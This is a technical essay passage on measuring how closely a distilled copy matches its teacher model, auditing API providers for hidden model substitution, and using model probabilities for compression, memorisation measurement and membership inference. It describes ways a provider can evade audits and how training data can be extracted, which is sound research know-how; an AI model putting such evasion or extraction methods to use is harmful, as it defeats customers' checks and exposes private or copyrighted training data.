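A student's average log-loss on the teacher's text equals the teacher's entropy plus the teacher's KL divergence from the student, which measures the student's error. The copier can always compute the log-loss of an autoregressive student, but can't tell how much of it is error without knowing the teacher's entropy. A log-loss of 1.30 nats per token means the copy is perfect if the teacher's entropy is also 1.30, but off by 0.50 nats per token if the entropy is 0.80.

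If an interface returns the log-probability of each token the teacher writes, the negative of their average estimates the teacher's entropy. Subtracting this from the student's cross-entropy on the same text gives an estimate of the divergence. If the cross-entropy is 1.30 nats per token and the entropy is 1.25, the divergence is 0.05 nats per token, or 50 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens. The student then typically gives such a text a probability about 5 × 10²¹ times smaller than the teacher does. For a single token, a divergence of 0.05 nats limits the total variation distance to about 0.16, but over 1,000 tokens the small differences usually add up until the distance is close to 1.

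This estimate can be noisy and even negative, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true divergence is 0.037 nats, but a single sample gives either +0.12 or −0.69. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by calculating the divergence at each position from both models' full next-token distributions, using samples only to determine the contexts. The copier then needs the probability of every possible next token, not just the sampled ones.

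Measuring the reverse divergence requires the teacher's log-probabilities for text that the student generated. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed interfaces return log-probabilities for generated tokens but not for supplied text, so a copier using one of them can measure only the forward divergence.

Without any probabilities from the teacher, the copier can still rank students by their log-loss on the teacher's text. The teacher's entropy is the same for all of them, so a student with a log-loss of 1.28 is 0.02 nats per token closer to the teacher than one with 1.30. The copier can also compare a student's average log-loss on the teacher's text with its average on text the student generated. If the two averages differ by more than sampling error, the distributions differ, but equal averages don't show that the distributions match.

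If the interface accepts prefixes, the copier can estimate the entropy by repeatedly sampling the next token after the same prefix, but the estimate tends to be too low. With 50 equally likely tokens and 1,000 samples, it is about 0.025 nats too low on average, so a divergence of 0.05 nats would look like 0.075 unless the copier corrects for the bias.

A student that can only sample can't compute even its log-loss. Its owner has to compare two collections of samples.

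### What a probability query is worth

*Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) studies testers that can draw samples from an unknown distribution and also query the probability of any outcome. In identity testing, the tester must accept if the unknown distribution equals a known one and reject if the total variation distance between them is at least ε, and it must be right at least two thirds of the time. The table gives the number of samples or queries needed for n possible outcomes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, with examples for n = 1 million and ε = 0.1.

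| Task | Samples only | Samples and probability queries |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an unknown distribution with a known one | √n/ε², or 100,000 | 1/ε, or 10 |
| Compare two unknown distributions | the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε², or 215,000 | 1/ε, or 10 |

A tester who has only samples learns about probabilities only from how often outcomes repeat. If a million outcomes are equally likely, the first repeat usually takes more than a thousand samples. Suppose the known distribution is uniform over the million outcomes, while the unknown one uses only half of them, each with twice the probability. No single sample from the unknown distribution looks unusual, but a single query for a sampled outcome's probability under that distribution returns two in a million instead of one in a million.

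More generally, if the distance is ε, at least a fraction ε of samples from the unknown distribution are more likely under it than under the known one. When ε is 0.1, each sample followed by a query has at least a 10% chance of revealing the difference, and 11 attempts reveal it more than two thirds of the time.

A copier with an autoregressive student can use this method, because the student is the known distribution and the teacher's log-probabilities are the answers to the queries. If the interface scores text that the copier supplies, the copier can also draw texts from the student and get their probabilities from the teacher, which also takes about 1/ε queries.

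Real students almost never match their teachers exactly, so the distance is usually more informative than a yes-or-no answer. If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, then

total variation distance = average over the teacher's texts x of max(0, 1 − q(x)/p(x)).

For the uniform guess in the three-bit example, q(x)/p(x) is always 1/2, so each sample contributes 1/2, which is the correct distance. Each contribution lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 texts give a standard error of at most 0.016, however many texts are possible. Canonne and Rubinfeld report that using samples alone to tell a small distance from a larger one can take at least on the order of n/log n samples for n possible outcomes, which is infeasible for whole texts.

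### Tests that use only text

These bounds apply to testers that must detect every possible difference. Practical tests for language models need fewer samples because they check only for particular kinds of difference.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares completions of the same prompt by counting the positions at which two completions have the same token. If two models have the same distribution, completions from different models should agree as often as completions from the same model. The experiments used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, with an average of 10 completions per prompt and up to 50 tokens per completion. They compared five open models with versions that had been watermarked or quantized (stored with fewer bits per parameter to save money). The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

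They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced a different output distribution than Meta's released parameters did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test is efficient partly because it treats each position separately, so it can detect only differences in how often each token appears at each position. It cannot distinguish the three-bit parity example from three independent coin flips, however many samples it uses, because every bit is 1 half the time in both cases.

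A provider can also hide a substitution by sending only some requests to the substitute model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed outputs from a quantized model with outputs from the original in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. When 20% came from the quantized model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

An auditor who can run the claimed model can use it as an evaluator even if the provider returns only text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025) request one response to each of 100 prompts and generate 100 responses to each prompt themselves. They score every response by how highly the claimed model ranks its tokens, then find the position of the provider's score among their own. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely. This test usually detected 4-bit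 quantization better than the test of Gao and colleagues, but neither reliably detected 8-bit quantization of two of the three models. A copier could run the same test with the student as the reference.

Honest providers also alter a model's output, for example by changing the temperature or adding instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this by first fitting the temperature that best explains a batch of responses. It then counts the responses that are still far more surprising than the claimed model would predict.

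With 200 requests, the company's test flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests could not detect this rate of substitution after the company calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation. But in one setting, the company's own test also could not detect substitution with the previous release of the same model.

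### Tests that use log-probabilities

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They do this 10 times on each of two occasions and compare the averages.

The method was tested on 290 versions of five open models, each slightly modified by changes including further training, added noise and removed parameters. Accuracy was the probability that a test gives a modified model a higher score than an unmodified one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

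| | Log-probability tracking | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.670 |
| Cost of hourly tests for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of further training, because changes to a model usually shift all its next-token probabilities slightly and the log-probabilities show these shifts directly. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter service returned log-probabilities.

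A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a text-only test. It searches for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model can then switch which token appears. The paper reports accuracy on par with the best methods that use log-probabilities. A tester could not use the low-temperature effect through an interface that fixes the temperature at 1.

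### Who can run the tests

A copier can run the student in full but sees the teacher only through its interface. Tests for exact equality have limited use because, with enough samples, they will reject almost any student. The copier learns more from the KL divergence or total variation distance between the two models.

To test a provider, a customer needs a reference to compare it with. For an open-weight model, they can run the published parameters themselves. For a closed model, they can compare the interface's current answers with its earlier ones, or compare an unofficial reseller with the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three unofficial services with the official ones, using the test of Gao and colleagues as one of its methods. In one service, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' outputs on two benchmarks. According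 to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts it uses.

An owner who suspects a copy can run the teacher in full and collect text from the suspected student. If a test shows that their distributions differ, that doesn't rule out copying, because an imperfect copy and an unrelated model both fail the test. Measuring the distance between the distributions helps somewhat more. Gao and colleagues estimated the distances among 13 models from text alone and found that models from the same family were closer than models of similar size. But shared features of the training data can also bring models closer, so a small distance doesn't prove copying. Zhu and colleagues contrast equality tests with fingerprints, which are meant to survive further training and so are better suited to tracing a model's origin.

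### Unstable outputs and false reports

An unchanged model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests a server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs. Cai and colleagues compared providers' greedy outputs with their own on 100 prompts and never found an exact match.

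Log-probabilities fluctuate for the same reason. The method of Canonne and Rubinfeld tolerates small relative errors in the reported probabilities, but errors in token probabilities multiply over a text. If every token's probability is 0.1% too high, the probability of a 1,000-token text is 2.7 times too high. Independent errors of that size, some high and some low, would mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 3%.

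Karvonen and colleagues remove most of the randomness by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed. With the correct model, over 98% of the tokens match, and the test detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The auditor needs the model's parameters, so customers of open-weight models can use the test, but someone copying a closed model can't.

False reports are a bigger problem because their errors may not average out. In the first example, the student had a log-loss of 1.30 and the teacher had an entropy of 1.25. If the provider reported every probability about 5% too low, the teacher's estimated entropy would rise to 1.30 and the student would appear to match it exactly. A copier could check the reports by repeatedly sampling the next token after the same prompt. If a token's true probability is 0.90 and the provider reports 0.856, the discrepancy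 would be about three times the standard error after about 400 samples.

A provider can also report correct probabilities for text that a different model wrote by running the claimed model over the finished text. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about checks that rely on a model's internal calculations. Correct probabilities therefore don't prove that the claimed model generated the text. A test like *API-TAIL* might still detect the substitution, because the claimed model would probably assign lower probabilities to that text than to its own.

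None of these tests works if the provider recognises the test requests and uses the genuine model only for those. *AgentProv* (2026) uses new test requests because a provider could replay the genuine model's answers to known ones without being detected. In a simulation in *CertClaim* (2026), two modified models passed the audit only if the provider recognised most of the test requests. Tests that resemble ordinary use are therefore harder to evade than repeated requests to continue the letter "x".

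Stronger guarantees require the provider's cooperation. Cryptography can prove that a provider ran a particular model, but in one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took more than 13 minutes. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces this work by auditing only a random selection of requests. Its check flags at least 1.3% of requests to a quantized model and one in 100,000 requests to an honest provider, so 3,000 audited requests would produce about 39 flags instead of almost none. Secure hardware can also certify which program is running. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced total output speed by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Customers can use this method only if the provider installs the hardware and lets them verify the certificates.

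## Uses of a copied model that need probabilities

Most people who use a language model only need it to generate text from prompts. They use it to answer questions, write code, call tools as an agent, or produce training text for other models, and they judge the output itself. A programmer can run the code and its tests. Someone who wants a more reliable answer can sample 20 answers and take the most common one. A student trained on text alone can do all of this, even if it never produces a string that the teacher would write once in a trillion attempts.

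Other uses need an evaluator. In the table, p(x) is the probability that a model gives to a text x.

| Use | Quantity needed | Whose probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless compression | −log₂ p(x) | Any model that the sender and receiver share |
| Ranking and anomaly detection | log p(x), often divided by the number of tokens | Any model that suits the data |
| Reinforcement learning | p_new(x) / p_old(x) | The model in training, after and before an update |
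| Speculative decoding | p(x) / q(x) | A large model p and a smaller model q |
| Measuring memorised text | p(passage given the text before it) | The model under study |
| Membership inference | log p(x) − log p_ref(x) | The model under study and a reference model |

A copier can use an autoregressive copy's own probabilities for compression, ranking and reinforcement learning. Memorisation and membership in the training data are specific to each model, so a copier can only use the copy to estimate them for the teacher. Some attacks on other models' safeguards also use a local model's probabilities or gradients.

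### Where the copy's own probabilities are enough

**Compression.** Arithmetic coding compresses a text x to about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the model's probability for the text. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part for the actual token, and divides that part again for the next token. The final interval has length p(x), and specifying a number inside it takes at most −log₂ p(x) + 2 bits. If each of 100 tokens has probability 0.1, the text takes at most 334 bits. The receiver runs the same model to turn the number back into tokens.

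Files compressed with an inaccurate copy can still be restored perfectly, but the compressed files are longer. If the files contain the teacher's text, the average increase is the KL divergence between the teacher and the copy. The sender and receiver must compute identical probabilities, because even a small rounding difference can corrupt the restored file.

If the sender and receiver have only a sampler, they can draw identical samples from a shared random seed, and the sender can transmit the position of the first sample that matches the text. Finding a match for the 100-token text would take about 10¹⁰⁰ samples. Matching one token at a time is feasible if the sampler can continue a given prefix, but it compresses less well. With ten equally likely tokens, each position takes about 4.7 bits to encode, compared with 3.3 bits per token for arithmetic coding.

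**Ranking and anomaly detection.** A program that corrects scanned text might have to choose between "the court adjourned" and "the count adjourned". If a model gives them log-probabilities of −9.1 and −13.7 nats, the first is about 100 times as likely. If the program could only draw samples, it would have to compare phrases that appear about once in 9,000 and once in 900,000 attempts. It could instead prompt the model to state which phrase is more likely, but the output might not match the model's own probabilities.

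Anomaly detection flags a text if its log-loss is unusually high. Suppose harmless lines in a server's log have log-losses of 20 to 30 bits, and a suspicious line has 60. A 30-bit line appears in about one sample in a billion, so a million samples would probably contain neither that line nor the suspicious one. A program that can only draw samples could compare each line with the most similar sample, but a changed digit in an account number may matter a lot while barely affecting the similarity.

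**Reinforcement learning.** Many methods train a model on answers that a slightly older version of it wrote. To correct for the difference, they weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. Some methods stop rewarding increases in the ratio beyond a limit such as 1.2, so that one batch of answers can't change the model too much. Both probabilities come from the copy, so the teacher isn't needed. If the copy could only sample, the copier could try random changes to its parameters and keep those that raise the average reward, but this usually takes many more samples.

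### Speculative decoding

A large autoregressive model normally needs one pass through the network for each token it writes, but it can score many supplied tokens in a single pass. Speculative decoding uses this to save time. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model scores them all at once. If q and p are the small and large models' next-token probabilities, the program accepts a drafted token a with probability

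min(1, p(a)/q(a)).

At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p(a) − q(a)).

The output has exactly the large model's distribution. The small model drafts a token a with probability q(a), and the probability that the program both drafts and accepts a is min(p(a), q(a)), where p(a) is the large model's probability. When p(a) is larger than q(a), the replacement step adds the missing p(a) − q(a). The overall chance of acceptance is the sum of min(p(a), q(a)) over all tokens, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' distributions.

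For example, suppose p is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and q gives each token 1/3. The program accepts about two thirds of the drafts, and the replacement is always the first token. If it accepts 80% of tokens and the small model drafts four at a time, each pass of the large model produces an average of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36 tokens.

A close copy of the teacher is therefore a good drafting model, but only for someone who can score the whole draft in one pass through the teacher. The teacher's owner can do this, but a customer with a text-only interface can't. Someone copying the teacher could also use a small copy to speed up a larger one.

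If the large model's program returned only a sampled token at each drafted position, it could keep the draft up to the first disagreement and then use the large model's token. The output would still follow the large model's distribution exactly, but more drafted tokens would be rejected than under the acceptance rule. In the three-token example, the acceptance rule would accept every token drafted by a perfect copy, but only 51% of those tokens would match the large model's sample.

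### Measuring memorised text

Language models can reproduce some passages from their training data word for word. To measure this, researchers split a passage into a prefix and a suffix and compute the probability that the model continues the prefix with exactly that suffix:

p_z = product of p(token | all earlier tokens), over the tokens of the suffix.

If each of the 50 tokens in a suffix has probability 0.9, the whole suffix has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. One pass through the model is enough to compute this. Someone who can only sample would need about 194 continuations on average to see the suffix once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) defines memorisation by the number of attempts a user needs to extract a passage with a given probability. If the suffix has probability p_z, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1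 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ, which in this example is 63% for 194 attempts and 95% for about 580.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. They started a new passage every 10 characters in each book, with 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. They counted a suffix as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. The results varied greatly between books and models. The table shows how much of two novels lies in suffixes with a probability of at least 1%.

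| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both novels. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but it reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter* when prompted with just the book's opening words and run with a deterministic decoding method. A low average can therefore hide a book that a model has memorised almost entirely, and ordinary text generation is enough to expose the most thoroughly memorised books.

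Sampling quickly becomes impractical as memorisation weakens. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 overlapping passages. At the 0.1% threshold, a suffix takes 1,000 attempts on average to appear once, so testing the whole book would take about 27 million continuations.

The researchers also needed to know how often a model would produce such a passage by chance. They tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one 2025 novel, every suffix had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. Sampling could not have shown such a wide gap between memorised and unseen text.

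### Membership inference

Membership inference asks whether a model's training data included a particular document, even if the model can't recite it. The simplest score is the model's average log-probability per token, since training on a document usually raises its probability. But simple or common text also scores well, so stronger methods subtract the log-probability from a reference model that did not train on the document:

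score = (1/T) × (log p(x) − log p_ref(x)), for a document of T tokens.

Researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a random member (a document in the training data) scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their attack compares a document's loss under the target model with its losses under 128 reference models, some of which were trained on the document. Under typical training conditions, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.62 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on each document, and 0.74 when the same model was trained on half as many documents, twice on each.

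In a more controlled experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They added one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs to the training data, choosing each by a coin flip. The institute's original run used the same data without the added documents, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

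A single exposure to an unseen document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.022 nats per token relative to the other document in the pair. The score that used a reference model had an AUC of 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it flagged only 3.8% of members. If 100 documents in a set of 10,000 were members, this test would flag about 4 members and 99 non-members. Scores without a reference model were close to chance.

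Combining evidence from several documents makes it easier to detect whether a model was trained on a collection. With 13 matched pairs and the original run as the reference, Banaei and colleagues could detect such training 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A real investigator would not have the original run. Fourteen pairs were enough when the reference was a model trained by the same recipe on the same data in a different order, but 87 were needed when it was the published checkpoint from before this training stage.

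Without probabilities, an investigator can test whether a document was in the training data by giving the model the document's beginning and comparing the model's continuations with the real text. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, measure how much of the real text is covered by runs of words that also appear in the continuations. In one test on a version of GPT-3.5, this gave an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method. But that test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members of the training data and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that differences between older and newer articles may affect such results.

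### What a copy reveals about its teacher's training data

A copy can sample well and still give rare strings very inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives a string probability 10⁻¹² and the copy gives it 10⁻²⁰. The copy is wrong by a factor of 100 million, but the string adds only

10⁻¹² × ln(10⁻¹² / 10⁻²⁰) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats

to the KL divergence. Even a million such strings would add only about 0.00002 nats.

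A copied model may give a very low probability to passages its teacher memorised. The teacher might give a passage probability 0.005 after the right prefix, but write that prefix only once in 10 billion answers. A copier who collected a million answers would almost certainly never see the passage, and the student might give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ after the same prefix, as Llama 3.1 did for a book that was not in its training data. If the copier already has the passage and the teacher's interface accepts prefixes, it makes more sense to test the teacher directly.

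The evidence for membership is also small compared with a copy's errors. In an example from the last section, the student diverged from its teacher by 0.05 nats per token, more than twice the average effect of one exposure in OLMo 2.

A copy can also mislead in the other direction. People who copy a model often start from an open model already trained on a large collection of text. If the copy reproduces a book, it may have learned the book from that earlier training rather than from the teacher.

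Still, some evidence about the teacher's training data passes to the student. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested students that had never seen the teacher's training examples. On average, distillation made membership inference less accurate, but some examples gained almost no protection. For 5% of the examples in one set of images, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. In one case, predictions on ten other images revealed with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, although only two of the ten showed birds.

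These results show that distillation doesn't reliably hide the teacher's training data. But the models were small, the students learned from the teacher's full output distributions, and the attacks normally used 100 extra models for calibration. The most direct attack trained and distilled a new teacher for each of these models, which would be extremely expensive for a large language model.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) examined word-for-word memorisation. They trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web documents, then trained one 1.4-billion-parameter student on the teacher's probabilities and another on text the teacher generated. They also trained a baseline model of the students' size directly on the documents. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not. Of these, the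 student trained on probabilities had memorised 18 and the student trained on text had memorised 50.

Both students had an advantage that most copiers would lack. The student trained on probabilities saw the teacher's own training documents, and the student trained on text learned from continuations of those documents' first 50 tokens. Even so, someone who used the text-trained student to look for the 1,955 passages would have missed 97% of them. The comparison model, which had no teacher, also memorised most of the passages that the students did. Borkar and colleagues note that an earlier study of machine translation found more inheritance, so the result may depend on the task.

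A copy provides better evidence about the data used to make it. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter student only on reasoning text from a teacher, then tries to tell which examples the student has seen. The method uses reinforcement learning to encourage the student to reconstruct the examples.

| Method | AUC, DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | AUC, Gemini 2.0 Flash as teacher |
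|---|---|---|
| Best score based on probabilities | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.890 | 0.825 |
| Sampling after training to reconstruct | 0.970 | 0.869 |

With one teacher, ordinary sampling did much better than using probabilities, and with the other it did about equally well, so probabilities are not always the better signal in practice. The comparison covers only particular ways of using probabilities. This kind of test could help a model's owner investigate whether someone trained a student on the model's text.

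In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tried to infer which questions and answers had been used in a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees a reference answer but the student does not. Their attack compares the student's token probabilities with those of eight reference models, and had an average AUC of 0.875 across 15 students. A text-only version checks whether the student's most likely token matches the next token of a sampled answer, and had an average AUC of 0.75. Both versions test for records used during distillation, not for the teacher's original training data.

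### Distilled copies and stolen weights

Someone who steals the teacher's weights (its trained parameters) can compute its exact next-token probabilities after any prefix, apart from rounding. This gives them the probability of any token or passage, even one the teacher would almost never produce. They could also repeat the measurements of Cooper and colleagues on the teacher itself. A copier who ran the same measurements on a student would learn what the student had memorised.

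In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on half of a collection of instructions and answers, and used the other half to distil smaller students by six methods. They then used seven attacks to look for the teachers' training examples in both the teachers and the students, so the results for the two can be compared directly. Attacking a teacher itself corresponds to having its weights.

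| Model family | Members found in the teacher | Members found in the students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18% | 1.6% |
| OPT | 37% | 1.8% |

These are averages across the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, so guessing would find 1% of members. The students revealed something about the teachers' data, but far too little to identify most examples. Among the OPT students, those trained on the teacher's text revealed more at low false-positive rates than those distilled by other methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's text sometimes repeated sentences from its training data.

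The teachers in this experiment were unusually easy to attack because they had been trained on only about 5,500 examples. Large models trained on most documents only once reveal much less, so even someone with the stolen weights may not be able to tell whether a single document was in the training data.

Students can appear less safe than their teachers. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that among 12 pairs of language models, the teachers protected member data better than the students. In theory, the best possible attack can't learn more from a student than from its teacher if the student learned about the data only through that teacher. But a particular attack may work better on the student, and a student that trains on some of the same documents can reveal them independently.

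Stolen weights have fewer advantages for uses that don't need probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's text can be much smaller than the teacher and cheaper to run, and it may write nearly as well. With a reasoning model, even someone who has the weights can't compute the overall probability of an answer in one pass.

An investigator also may not need the teacher's weights to measure memorisation or to test whether a text was in its training data. The basic measurements use log-probabilities, which an interface that scores supplied text can return.
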